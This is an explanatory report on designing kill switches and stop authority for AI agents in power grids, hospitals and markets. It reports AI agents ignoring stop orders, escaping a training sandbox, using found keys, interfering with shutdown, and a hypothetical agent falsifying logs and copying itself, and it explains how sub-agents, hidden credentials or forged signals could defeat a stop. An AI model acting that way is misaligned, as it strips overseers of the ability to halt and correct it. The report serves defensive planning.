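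The vendor can spot problems that affect many customers, which a single customer can't. If its data update swaps switch labels at 30 power companies, it should withdraw the update after the first report and warn the other 29. It should not remotely halt a switching sequence, because it doesn't know whether a crew is waiting for the next step.

The model developer is better placed than the operator to notice a fault in the model, or a customer who is using several accounts for an attack. The developer should act first if the operator is the attacker, or if the agent has started to act on systems the operator doesn't control. But cutting off the model does not delete instructions already waiting at a substation, so the developer can't complete the stop alone.

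A cloud provider has the weakest case for ordering a stop. It can see how much computing an agent uses but may know little about what the agent is doing, and switching off the computers running the agent could also take down the operator's monitoring tools. Cutting a data centre's electricity would be even less selective. In June, Amazon had a supplier's power over Anthropic but reported its finding to the company and to officials. Reporting is usually the right first step for a cloud provider, unless nobody closer to the agent can stop it.

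The state may have intelligence that no company has, and it doesn't profit from keeping the agent running, but it is slow. On June 12, nine hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the shutdown. In that time, a faulty agent cutting off 300 homes a minute would cut off 162,000 on a large enough network. The state is therefore poorly suited to act first on a fault in one control room. Its power is more useful when harm is spreading between companies, or when a company with control refuses to act.

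These parties should not need one another's consent to stop what they control. Suppose each has an even chance of recognising a real incident in time. If any one of the five can order a stop, the chance that all of them miss the incident is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

If all five must agree, 3% is instead the chance that the stop happens. Letting any one of them act leads to more mistaken stops. If each has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping the agent in a given month, the chance that at least one does so is about 4.9%. That may be acceptable if mistaken stops are small and short.

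The calculation assumes that the parties reach their judgements independently. Several companies called the government in June, but if they were all repeating Amazon's finding, their calls added little to it. Before a long stop, a reviewer should ask where each warning came from.

When each party can order a stop independently, one party's stop can also surprise the others. CEPA, a policy institute, notes that the June shutdown came with no warning or transition period. If a model were shut down that way while the power company's agent was halfway through a sequence, the engineers would have to work out where it had stopped. Each party therefore needs a phone number that someone answers at any hour, and must be required to call the control room before ordering a stop, or immediately afterwards if there is no time.

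### Who decides, what stops and on what grounds

By October 2026, legislators were proposing emergency powers over AI. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains dangerously unclear who may order a shutdown, what it would shut off, and when it is justified. The June order illustrates all three problems. A single cabinet member gave it, it affected far more people than it named, and Lutnick did not give Anthropic specific reasons.

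Graduated orders would help an official decide how much to shut off. Tools for this already exist within single companies. Scribner describes a product from MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. An official's orders could follow similar steps.

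In June, the government could have suspended Fable and left Mythos with its approved users, since the jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards. It could also have asked Anthropic to send every request related to cybersecurity to a weaker model. This would have been less reassuring, because Anthropic would have used classifiers to identify those requests, and the government doubted that Anthropic's classifiers worked. A smaller stop is suitable only if it doesn't depend on the control that may have failed.

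Limited evidence can justify only a short stop. The June order had no end date, and Kessler told Congress that such a letter did not need formal approval from the other departments that review licence applications. The courts were too slow to help. The customer sued 11 days after the order, and the controls ended a week later.

Anthropic had reasons not to sue. *The Once and Future Fable* suggests that the company might well have won, but that going to court would probably have ended any chance of a negotiated solution. A review should therefore start automatically, even if the company doesn't complain. If the evidence is secret, the reviewer needs clearance to see it. The reviewer should ask whether the evidence supports a stop of that size and what the company must do to end the stop.

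Inside an operator, the person who decides whether to stop an agent may be an engineer working alone at night. Stopping an agent causes visible disruption, and nobody may ever see the incident it prevented. Hospital staff who suspended a session after every alarm would nearly always be wrong, yet they would be doing what the hospital wanted. The operator should promise not to discipline anyone for a stop they ordered in good faith, even if it proves unnecessary. The promise should not cover someone who stops an agent out of spite, and it need not protect the operator from claims by customers.

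Managers can undermine that promise by reversing a stop as soon as it becomes inconvenient. A simple safeguard is to let a manager request a restart but not cancel the stop. The agent would then stay off until the company had completed its normal checks.

For the power company, the division of authority might look like this:

| Party | What it may stop on its own authority | What it must then do |
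|---|---|---|
| Engineer on duty | Any sequence, or the agent's whole account, on suspicion alone | Record the reason and take over unfinished work |
| Software vendor | A faulty update, for every customer | Call each control room that has installed it |
| Model developer | One customer's access, or a faulty model for everyone | Give control rooms time to reach a hold point, unless the agent is already doing harm |
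| Cloud provider | The computers running the agent, if nobody closer can stop it | Tell the operator what else will go down |
| Government | A named agent, customer or model, if the companies fail to act | Give written reasons within 24 hours and end the order after seven days, unless an independent reviewer extends it |

Two of these parties may give conflicting instructions. The government might order a model shut down immediately while an engineer needs ten minutes to restore a town's supply. The engineer should then be able to choose the safest way to carry out the order within a fixed time limit, but not to refuse it.

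## Building the stop for a deployed AI agent

The authority to stop an agent is of little use without a control that works. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta, gave an AI agent called OpenClaw access to her email and told it to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting messages without asking. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue repeatedly ordered it to stop, but it carried on. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes her post: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent and end the program.

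Yue had first tried the agent on a small set of emails. Her real inbox was much larger, and the agent lost her instruction during "compaction", when its software condenses the record of a long session so that the model can still process it. A typed "stop" normally goes into the same record as more text for the model, and the agent halts only if the model then proposes no more steps. Ending the program worked because it didn't depend on the model's response.

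Automatic stops can fail too. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment that should have kept it offline. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert came about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives almost the same times.

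The stop time was therefore about 2 hours and 42 minutes, of which the alert and acknowledgement took 15 minutes. Ten days earlier, Scribner had described a new OpenAI procedure that required staff to pause an agent's activity unless they established within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If the procedure covered this training run, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. An automatic stop should report whether it has worked, and someone should have a second control ready in case it hasn't.

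### Seven places to stop an agent

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches into "intervention levels", which range from the chips and buildings an AI system needs to the software and networks it acts through. A level can offer both narrow and broad stops. On a network, for example, an operator can block one address or disconnect many.

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, describe a ladder of six responses to an AI system that has escaped control:

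1. The developer or the company using the system detects the problem.
2. The developer or cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system from the network or cancels its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre operator shuts down the facility.
5. Authorities compel internet companies to disconnect the facility.
6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts off its grid electricity.

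The table below combines the two schemes and divides the operator's own controls more finely. The times are rough estimates for organisations that have prepared.

| Where the stop acts | Intervention owner | Time once someone orders it | What else goes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The operator, or a vendor that runs the agent for it | Seconds | Usually nothing |
| Tool permissions | Whoever runs the system that the tool controls | Seconds to a minute | Other jobs that need the same permission |
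| Credentials | Whoever issued them | Seconds to an hour or more | Anything else that uses the same account |
| Network connection | The operator's network staff, or internet companies outside | Minutes inside the company, much longer outside | Monitoring and remote support on the same connection |
| Model access | The model developer, or a cloud provider that hosts the model | Minutes for one customer, perhaps hours for all | Every service that relies on that access |
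| Computing facility | The data centre operator | Minutes to hours | Other customers' software in the same facility |
| Electricity | The utility or grid operator | No fast legal route in the United States | Anything on the same supply without backup power |

The narrowest stop ends a single task and leaves the agent's other work running. But the agent may have started sub-agents to do parts of the job. If these run as separate programs, they can continue after the first agent has stopped. A job that the agent has scheduled for 6 p.m. will also still start, because a different program launches it. The operator therefore needs a record of everything each agent has started or scheduled, so that one command can end all of it.

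An operator can change an agent's tool permissions to remove one ability and leave the rest. The power company could stop its agent from sending switching instructions while still letting it read switch positions, which might help engineers work out what has gone wrong. This would not cancel instructions already waiting at substations or block other routes to the same result, such as an email from the agent asking a crew to open the switch by hand.

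**Credentials.** An agent proves its identity to other systems with credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens. It typically presents a long-lasting key to a login service and receives a token, which is a temporary pass valid for, say, an hour. Many systems check only that a token is genuine and hasn't expired. If the operator cancels the key, the agent can't get another token, but its current one may still work until it expires.

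An operator also has to know about a credential to cancel it. Colgan and colleagues note that AI agents have already acquired and used credentials, tokens and accounts that their operators did not know about. According to TechSpot, OpenAI has confirmed that its agents used developer keys they found online to access US Census Bureau data. Cancelling the accounts OpenAI had given those agents would not have cancelled the keys. For the same reason, MuleSoft's claim that with its agent kill switch "the kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it" can be true only of credentials the product controls.

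**Network connection.** If an agent's software runs in a rented data centre, the operator can block its connection to the control room. The agent may keep running, but its new instructions no longer reach the control room. Jobs already running there continue, including any sub-agents. An outsider would find it much harder to impose this block. Colgan and colleagues point out that authorities would have to reach many private companies to close every network path to a facility, and that the legal powers for this are untested, unsuitable or both. One missed path could keep the agent connected.

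*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines the most extreme version of a stop, a global internet shutdown, as an option for an AI system that has spread around the world and poses a catastrophic threat. Using it to stop a faulty agent in a hospital or a power company would do far more harm than the fault.

**Model access.** When a developer cuts off a customer, the customer's agents receive no more output from the model. The developer would do this by disabling or throttling several technical processes, not by flipping a physical switch, as DW explains. Instructions already sent remain in effect, and the agent's software may be set to switch to another supplier's model when the first stops responding. Cutting off all customers also affects those who had nothing to do with the problem. NEPIC, an industry group in north-east England, notes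 that the US order of June 2026 cut off British users without warning.

**Computing facility.** A data centre operator can turn off the machines that run an agent. This also stops any sub-agents on those machines, but copies in other data centres keep running. Colgan and colleagues warn that the operator may be unwilling, impossible to reach or compromised.

One proposal would build the stop into AI chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with valid authorisation, according to Scribner. Slashdot, a technology news site, summarises a similar plan in which a regulator would periodically renew each chip's licence, and the chip would stop or slow down if the licence expired. The chips would not need to receive a shutdown command, which helps if someone has blocked the connection. But if licences lasted a month, a chip might run for weeks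 after the regulator decided not to renew. Existing versions of the technology also need better protection against people trying to get around them.

### Why cutting the power is slow

Colgan and colleagues looked into what unplugging the computers would involve in the United States and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly within the law.

They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical company that licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented computers in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It also creates new credentials under the company's billing account, so nobody has a full list of what it can access. The developer has no control over the adapted agent or the computers. The company's monitoring shows nothing wrong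 because the agent sends it false logs.

That leaves the data centre operator, but if it refuses to act, officials would probably need a court order, and the agent could use the delay to copy itself elsewhere. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the laws governing the grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. Lawmakers did not foresee that an event inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away.

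Even a lawful order might not work. Officials would first have to find the right building, and running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so there are more possible sites and they are less visible. Data centres also have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US energy department told East Coast data centres to run on backup generators so that households could have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

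An effective power cut would therefore have to include the data centre's generators and batteries, which in practice would require the operator's cooperation or physical access to the site. A willing operator can act without any of these legal difficulties. OpenAI, for instance, has promised to reduce electricity use at the US campuses it develops directly when an emergency strains the grid (Geman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*). Using less power is easier than shutting down, but the pledge shows that operators have practical control over the power their sites use.

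Colgan and colleagues exclude emergencies so grave that officials would disregard the law, and they assume that the agent can't quickly re-establish itself on other computers. If it could, cutting the power would be even less useful. They call grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop", and the evidence about backup power alone justifies that description.

The earlier responses might fail in four ways. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. An intruder or the AI system itself may have turned the developer's monitoring and credentials against it. Or people may take too long to agree that control has been lost. These failures are not necessarily independent, because a capable AI system could cause all four by deceiving the people in charge.

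Cutting power to the data centre is the wrong response to most faults in critical systems, because it would not delete the instructions waiting at the power company's substations.

### Models that nobody can recall

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine its output. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can cut off access to the model. If it publishes them, creating what is called an open-weight model, anyone with suitable computers can download and run the model. The developer can remove the download page, but it can't recall the copies or switch them off.

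A rule that requires only developers to have a kill switch would therefore not cover a hospital's agent that runs an open-weight model on the hospital's own servers. The same gap exists with some closed models because, as in the Brown scenario, a developer may license the model's weights to a customer and give up operational control.

The operator can still stop its own agent without calling a developer, because it controls the agent's tasks, permissions, credentials, network and computers. An operator with its own copy of the model is also less exposed to an order like the one in June. But no developer is watching how the model behaves across many customers.

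For critical systems, the shutdown requirement should therefore apply to the operator, whatever model it uses. Developers can also be required to have a kill switch for the models they host.

This doesn't work against a criminal who runs an open-weight model, because they will not comply with a shutdown requirement. The remaining options are to find the computers, block their connections or protect the systems under attack. Chip licences could help in principle because they would stop the hardware whatever model it runs. But Scribner notes that countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge chips, and it wouldn't affect chips people already own.

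### Design rules for the stop path

The stop path is everything between a person's decision to stop an agent and the agent's last action, including the button, the network and the software that carries out the order. Most importantly, it runs outside the model and does not need the model's cooperation. Fortune (2026) reported that AI models have interfered with shutdown in tests. A stop can also fail without interference from the model if software drops an instruction, as happened to Yue.

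The stop should be in a separate program that the agent has no permission to change, and the system that receives the agent's instructions should enforce it. The power company's control system can reject any instruction the model produces. Evidence of what the agent does should also be kept where the agent can't change it. In the Brown scenario, the company relied on logs that the agent could falsify, so it would have had no reason to press a stop button even if it had one.

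Monitoring by a second AI model is useful but should not be the only way to trigger the stop. Scribner describes how Anthropic tested the monitoring for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. A person who notices something wrong needs to be able to stop the agent even if no alarm has sounded.

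Every agent also needs its own identity and a current list of its permissions. If an agent shares a login with two engineers, closing the account locks out the people who are supposed to take over. If five agents share a login, the operator can't stop a faulty one without stopping the other four, and can't tell from the log which of them sent an instruction. The list has to include sub-agents, scheduled jobs and any credentials the agent has created. It is safest to prevent agents from creating credentials and have a person approve each exception.

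No list will be complete, which is why short-lived credentials are needed. Suppose the power company's agent has a one-hour token and is wrongly cutting off an average of 300 homes a minute. If the control system checks only the token's expiry time, and the agent renewed the token just before the company cancelled its key, the agent could cut off another 18,000 homes. A five-minute token would limit that to 1,500.

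That is still as much harm as the company has decided to tolerate. The control system should therefore check every instruction against an up-to-date list of cancelled credentials, with expiry as a fallback for any that someone has missed. Short lifetimes also make agents more dependent on the login service. A five-minute token needs renewing 288 times a day, and engineers need to plan for outages, because every agent that relies on the service will lose access if it is down for more than five minutes.

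A stop command may also fail to arrive because the network is down. Designers can address this by requiring the agent to have regular permission to continue. The control room's software might send an "all clear" every ten seconds. If the control system missed three in a row, it would reject further instructions from the agent and alert the engineers. A broken cable would then stop the agent within about 30 seconds, whereas with an ordinary stop button, the agent would keep running and the button would not work.

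The "all clear" signal must come from a system that the agent can't control, or a faulty agent could keep itself running. Loss of the signal must also lead to a safe state, which for the power company means that the agent stops at a hold point and an engineer takes over. An agent that simply froze could leave a town on one overloaded line. The number of missed signals that triggers the stop is a compromise. If the company waits for 30, the agent may run unsupervised for five minutes, but if it acts on one, any brief network fault will interrupt the agent's work.

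### When the switch is the target

An intruder could use a stop path to interrupt a critical service. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues along these lines that compulsory kill switches would create the danger they are meant to prevent. The people who proposed licensed chips also warned that criminals might target the mechanism, according to Slashdot's summary.

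The objection is strongest against a single remote switch for many operators. If one government office could halt the agents in every hospital in a country, an intruder in that office could do so too. Hospitals that relied on their agents might all have to return to manual work in the same hour. Securing the office would reduce the risk, but the possible damage would still be enormous.

The objection that an attacker could misuse the stop is much weaker when the stop is a switch in one control room. If an intruder presses the power company's stop button, the agent loses access, its sequences go to hold points, and engineers do the switching themselves. This is a nuisance, and it could be dangerous during a storm, but the same intruder could do far worse by taking control of an agent that nobody could stop. The best protection is to make the stop lead to a condition the operator can tolerate,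 so that a false stop causes some delay and an attacker gains little by triggering one.

The company should still make the switch hard to misuse. A few measures cover most of the risk:

- The stop button uses separate accounts from the agent and from ordinary office computers, so a stolen office password can't operate it.
- One engineer can stop the company's own agent, but restarting it takes two people.
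- A stop that affects many organisations, such as a vendor withdrawing an update from every customer, also takes two people unless the harm is already under way.
- Every use of the switch alerts the control room, so that engineers notice a stop that none of them ordered.

An intruder may want to disable the switch and keep the agent running. Blocking the regular "all clear" signal would stop the agent, but an attacker who can forge the signal could keep it running. The software should therefore sign each signal cryptographically so that the control system can check who sent it and when. Engineers also need a physical control that works without a password, because they could be locked out if an intruder changed the passwords or someone forgot one.

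Security can also make a stop too slow. An engineer who has to find a second approver, log in and enter a code from a phone will lose the first minute or two. It makes sense to put the strictest checks on restarts and very broad stops, and to let one person operate the local button immediately.

### The power company's stop path, step by step

The power company can now put these controls in order. In the mislabelled-switch example, the agent sends one instruction a minute, and half of them are wrong. The company limits the agent to three sequences at a time, one for each engineer on duty. A single button starts the stop. Times in the table start from the first wrong instruction.

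| Time | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The first wrong instruction cuts off 600 homes. | The agent |
| 1:00 | Readings from customers' meters raise an alert. | Monitoring software that the agent can't change |
| 2:00 | An engineer presses the stop button. | The engineer on duty |
| 2:01 | The control system rejects all new instructions from the agent. | The control system |
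| 2:05 | The control system deletes instructions waiting at substations. | The control system |
| 2:10 | The login service cancels the credentials of the agent and its sub-agents. | The login service |
| 2:30 | A separate program ends the agent's tasks and removes its scheduled jobs. | The company's servers |
| 3:00 | An engineer confirms that no substation has carried out an instruction since 2:05. | The engineer on duty |
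| 5:00 | The shift manager warns the vendor and the model developer. | The shift manager |
| 13:00 | All three sequences are at hold points. | Three engineers |

At an average of 300 homes a minute, about 625 homes lose power before the control system deletes the last waiting instruction, well within the company's limit of 1,500. Cancelling credentials and ending tasks come later because the control system has already cut the agent off from the switches. Both steps still matter because the agent might have access to other systems, and a scheduled job could start sending instructions again if someone restored its permissions by mistake.

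Feldgoise and colleagues recommend asking, before any shutdown order, how anyone will verify that the shutdown has worked. Here the engineer verifies it with the check at 3:00, which should use reports from the substations.

Now suppose the control system does not respond to the button. At 2:10 the button's warning light shows that no confirmation has arrived, and by 3:00 the engineer has pulled a physical switch that disconnects the agent from the control system. By then about 900 homes have lost power. Substations are still holding two wrong instructions that the control system should have deleted, and these cut off another 1,200 homes, bringing the total to about 2,100, which is over the limit.

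The company could look for a faster backup, but letting only one of the agent's instructions wait at a time would be simpler. The worst case would then be about 900 homes plus 600, or about 1,500. The restriction would slow the agent during normal work, so the company would have to decide whether the extra safety was worth the delay.

None of the steps in the first three minutes depends on an outside company. The vendor and the model developer become essential only if the agent has reached systems beyond the power company's control, or if the same fault is affecting other customers. In either case, the company needs contractual commitments from them. TechTarget advises technology managers to consider intervention capabilities in their vendor contracts even before the law requires them. The power company's contract should specify how quickly the developer will cut off its agents when asked,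 which copies and sub-agents the cut-off covers, and how much warning the control room will get if the developer has to stop the model for its own reasons.

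## Planning for the damage a stop can do and for the restart

Even when the right person orders a stop and it reaches the right system in time, it can do harm, because other people and systems depend on the system that stopped. Their reactions can spread the harm. This happened in well-documented cases on stock markets in 2010 and 2015, and it has happened several times on US power grids since 2024. A shutdown plan therefore has to cover the hours and days after the stop, including how to continue the service without the AI and how to restart the AI.

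### Two kinds of pause on May 6, 2010

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account of the crash, a joint report by staff of the SEC and the US futures regulator. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500), worth about $4.1 billion. The seller's algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as others traded more.

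By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1%. Buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. An automatic control at the futures exchange CME then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

Many individual shares and funds continued to fall. According to the joint report, many trading firms had set their software to pause after a sharp price move so staff could check the firm's risks. These firms normally supplied many of the offers to buy. Orders to sell kept arriving, including stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once it falls to a set price. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices.

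CME's pause stopped buyers and sellers together and ended for everyone at the same time. When a firm paused on its own, it withdrew its offers to buy, but other people's orders to sell remained. Pausing was a sensible precaution for any one firm, but when many paused within a few minutes, the market lost much of its capacity to absorb sales.

Some evidence suggests that the five-second pause caused the recovery. CME Group points out that the E-mini and comparable share-market products moved almost together until the pause, after which only the E-mini stopped falling. But CME was defending its own safeguard, and one episode can't show whether the price would have stopped falling without the pause.

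Stopping one AI agent can also cause harm if another keeps doing the opposite half of the job. Suppose one hospital agent arranges admissions and another arranges discharges. If an alarm suspends only the discharge agent, patients keep arriving and the wards fill up. The hospital should pause non-urgent admissions at the same time, or have staff take over discharges immediately.

### More than a thousand halts in one day

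Limit up-limit down (LULD), the rule that pauses trading in single shares, was a response to the 2010 crash. It usually causes little disruption. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 10,763 pauses that year, about 43 per trading day, and recommends no change to the price bands. On August 24, 2015, however, there were 1,278 pauses. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in just 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds whose own shares trade on an exchange.

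Such a fund might hold shares in 500 companies. Its price normally stays close to the value of those holdings because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. To do this, they need current prices for the holdings and confidence that they can trade both the fund and the shares it holds.

Traders had neither that morning. Prices were already falling before the market opened at 9:30, according to the summary of the SEC staff's research note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The New York Stock Exchange opens shares partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, although their shares were trading elsewhere. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, later said that some exchange-traded products seemed to have traded far below the value of their holdings, Markets Media reported.

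WisdomTree, which issues these funds, argues that repeated halts delayed agreement on what US shares were worth. Its fund of Japanese shares traded normally even though the Japanese market was closed, because traders knew the closing prices and could estimate current values from them.

The late openings also weakened another safety control. The S&P 500 index mostly uses prices from each company's main exchange, so until a share opened in New York, the index used Friday's closing price. The official index fell by no more than 5.2% that day, while the holdings of the largest fund that tracks it fell 8% when valued at current prices. The market-wide circuit breaker required a 7% fall in the official index, so it did not trip.

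Some investors may also have rushed to substitutes. Gerig and Murphy (2016) found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that the quarter of funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that moved least closely with it. They suggest that these funds are obvious ones to sell when investors want to get out of US shares quickly.

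The halts were partly a result of the trouble. Gerig and Murphy trace the funds' price swings to a surge in trading and a shortage of waiting orders. *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) notes that a fund holding no New York-listed shares had just as large a discount as one that tracked the S&P 500, which missing New York prices can't explain. The halts probably worsened a fall that heavy selling had started. They may also have slowed the recovery, since 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows.

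Stopping an AI agent can also freeze information that other systems use. If the power company's agent maintains the list of switch positions, the list stops being updated when the agent is stopped. A planning tool that reads the list may then treat hour-old positions as current, just as the index treated Friday's prices as Monday's. The stop should therefore mark all the information the agent maintained as out of date, and any trigger that relies on that information should alert a person.

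### When data centres leave the grid together

A power grid must always produce as much electricity as its customers are using. If a large amount of demand suddenly disappears, voltage and frequency rise, and equipment may disconnect to prevent damage. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, examines one such loss in its *Incident Review*. On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centres, suddenly disappeared. That is more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Henry's *Large Load Risk* places the event in Northern Virginia.

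It began when a device that protects a transmission line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic controls disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it three times from each end. This caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds, each shorter than a tenth of a second.

Data centres have batteries to carry them through brief dips in grid power, and can normally return to the grid quickly. But some also had software that counted the dips and, after three within a minute, switched the data centre to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. Grid operators had to bring the voltage down, but the event did no serious harm.

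Both controls were reasonable. Reconnecting a line restores service after a passing fault, and counting dips protects computers from an unreliable supply. Nobody had checked what would happen when reconnecting the line produced the pattern of dips that set off the other control.

Programmers could easily create the same problem with AI agents. Suppose a hospital group's patient-record system fails for ten seconds. The software around the agents retries each failed request three times, and any agent that gets three errors within a minute suspends itself. The ten-second fault would then stop every agent using the records until staff restarted each one.

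A larger loss on July 22, 2026, became a cascade. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power after a line fault in the same region. It was the largest such event for PJM, the regional grid operator. Preliminary figures from the utility, Dominion, show a first loss of 2,970 megawatts. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect about a minute later. Dominion's two figures add up to slightly more than PJM's total. PJM reported large swings in voltage and frequency but no significant effect on reliability.

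According to Power Magazine, many data centres disconnect from the grid at once because their controls are sensitive and companies copied the same designs from one campus to the next. Designers make the controls sensitive because switching to batteries costs almost nothing, while losing the computers costs a great deal. NERC is due to submit its first standards for large computing sites by the end of 2026, but Wharton doesn't expect minimum requirements for staying connected through a voltage dip until 2027.

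In both events the computers kept running on backup power, so the problem affected the grid rather than the data centres' customers. An order to shut down a large AI data centre could have the same effect on the grid. Unless the AI is doing serious harm, the data centre's operator should call the grid operator first and reduce the centre's power demand in steps.

### When many operators rely on one model

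A widely used AI model, like a data-centre design copied across sites, exposes many users to the same problem. If 20 hospital groups build their agents on the same model, one fault, outage or government order can stop all of them within the same hour, as Anthropic's customers found in June 2026. If the groups also share a monitoring model, a heatwave that makes harmless sessions look unusual could set off all their triggers at once.

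Each group's plan might work if no other group were in trouble at the same time. Suppose each of 20 groups needs 85 temporary staff to replace its AI agents, and the region is served by one staffing agency with 300 people available. The agency could supply three groups in full, but if all 20 call, they will ask for 1,700 people.

Switching to another model has the same weakness. Suppose two suppliers each serve half of the hospitals, and each has 20% more computing capacity than it normally uses. If one stops, the other can take on only a fifth of the displaced work. The rest of the displaced hospitals may get no service, or the extra demand may slow the service for everyone, including the second supplier's existing hospitals.

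Purchasing agents can add to the rush. IT Brew (2025) describes a hypothetical agent with a rule to order 12 months of stock from China at the best price. Its interviewee, Atanasoff, warns that the surge in demand could affect prices, and that such marketplaces have no circuit breakers. If a supplier's ordering system stopped and many companies' agents turned to the same alternative supplier, they could buy all of that supplier's stock before anyone noticed.

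A hospital that uses two models has to test and secure both and train staff on both, and it may do each of these jobs badly. A shared model also lets the developer correct a fault for everyone at once. It seems reasonable to use one model for most work and keep an alternative for tasks that can't wait. The alternative should not depend on the same model, cloud provider or login service. The hospital should also ask the alternative's provider how many other customers have the same emergency plan, and pay for reserved capacity if most of them do.

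### Choosing and staffing a fallback mode

McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that an AI kill switch could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. The plan should start with a list of everyone and everything that uses the agent's output or waits for its actions. For a hospital group's rebooking agents, the list includes patients, clinics, the patient transport service and any software that reads the appointment list. The group should also record how long each can manage without the agents.

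Those times help determine the fallback mode, the way of running the service while the AI is off. A hospital may need several:

| Fallback mode | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff do the work by hand. | Urgent tasks, or small numbers of them | It is slow, and staff lose practice. |
| Older or simpler software takes over. | Routine tasks with clear rules | Someone has to keep its data and accounts current. |
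| A different AI model takes over. | Large numbers of varied tasks | It may share a fault or a supplier with the first. |
| The service stops for a while. | Tasks that can wait | Work piles up for the restart. |

The group then has to check that it has enough people to take over from the agents, which handle 10,000 sessions a day. If a person needs six minutes for each session, replacing the agents would take 1,000 hours of work a day, or 125 people on eight-hour shifts. If the group has only 40 trained booking staff, they can handle 3,200 sessions a day, and the other 6,800 have to wait.

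This assumes the staff are still good at booking by hand. If they have barely done it for a year, they might need nine minutes per booking and handle only about 2,100 a day. The group can still cope if no more than 2,000 sessions a day are urgent and staff know which ones. It has to rank the sessions by urgency before the stop and store the ranking where staff can reach it without the agents.

A small amount of regular manual work would keep staff in practice. If the group sent 400 ordinary sessions a day to its 40 staff, each would spend about an hour a day on them, or about 40 hours in total. The group may find that time hard to justify in a year without a stop. The alternative is to assume that staff will work more slowly during a stop and plan for a smaller service.

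### Stopping in stages and telling people

A category 1 stop lets the agents finish their current tasks. If nothing is wrong with the agents, this also gives the fallback mode time to start. The hospital group could move one clinic at a time to manual booking, starting with the clinics that depend least on the agents.

Some exchanges have a slower mode between normal trading and a halt. When prices on the German exchange Xetra become too volatile, it switches from continuous trading to an auction, Markets Media reported. Similarly, an AI agent could be allowed only to propose actions, which a person would carry out. Staff could still use the agent's knowledge, but this would save little time if they had to check every proposal carefully.

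When an agent is already doing harm, the operator has to stop it at once and can phase in only the fallback mode. The hospital group might block every agent within seconds, then send its booking staff to the cancer clinics before the dermatology clinics.

People who don't know the agent has stopped can make the disruption worse. A clinic that gets no reply may send the same request three times, and each copy may later become a separate booking. Users should be told, by a route that doesn't use the agent, what has stopped, which information is now out of date, where to send urgent requests and when the next update will come.

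The operator also has to save the agent's records before the stop destroys them. Ending a program can erase the agent's working memory, and deleting its pending instructions removes the evidence of what it was about to do. The stop should first copy both to a place the agent can't change, if this takes no more than a second or two. Investigators need these records to find the cause of the problem, and staff need them to identify patients for whom the agent had started a change but not finished it.

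### How a reopening auction works

Exchanges usually restart a halted share with an auction. During the pause, traders can enter orders, but no trades happen. The exchange then finds the price at which the most shares would change hands, and completes all those trades together at that price. Suppose a share was at $50 before the halt and traders have entered these orders:

| Price | Shares buyers want at this price | Shares sellers offer at this price | Shares that would trade |
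|---|---|---|---|
| $49 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| $48 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
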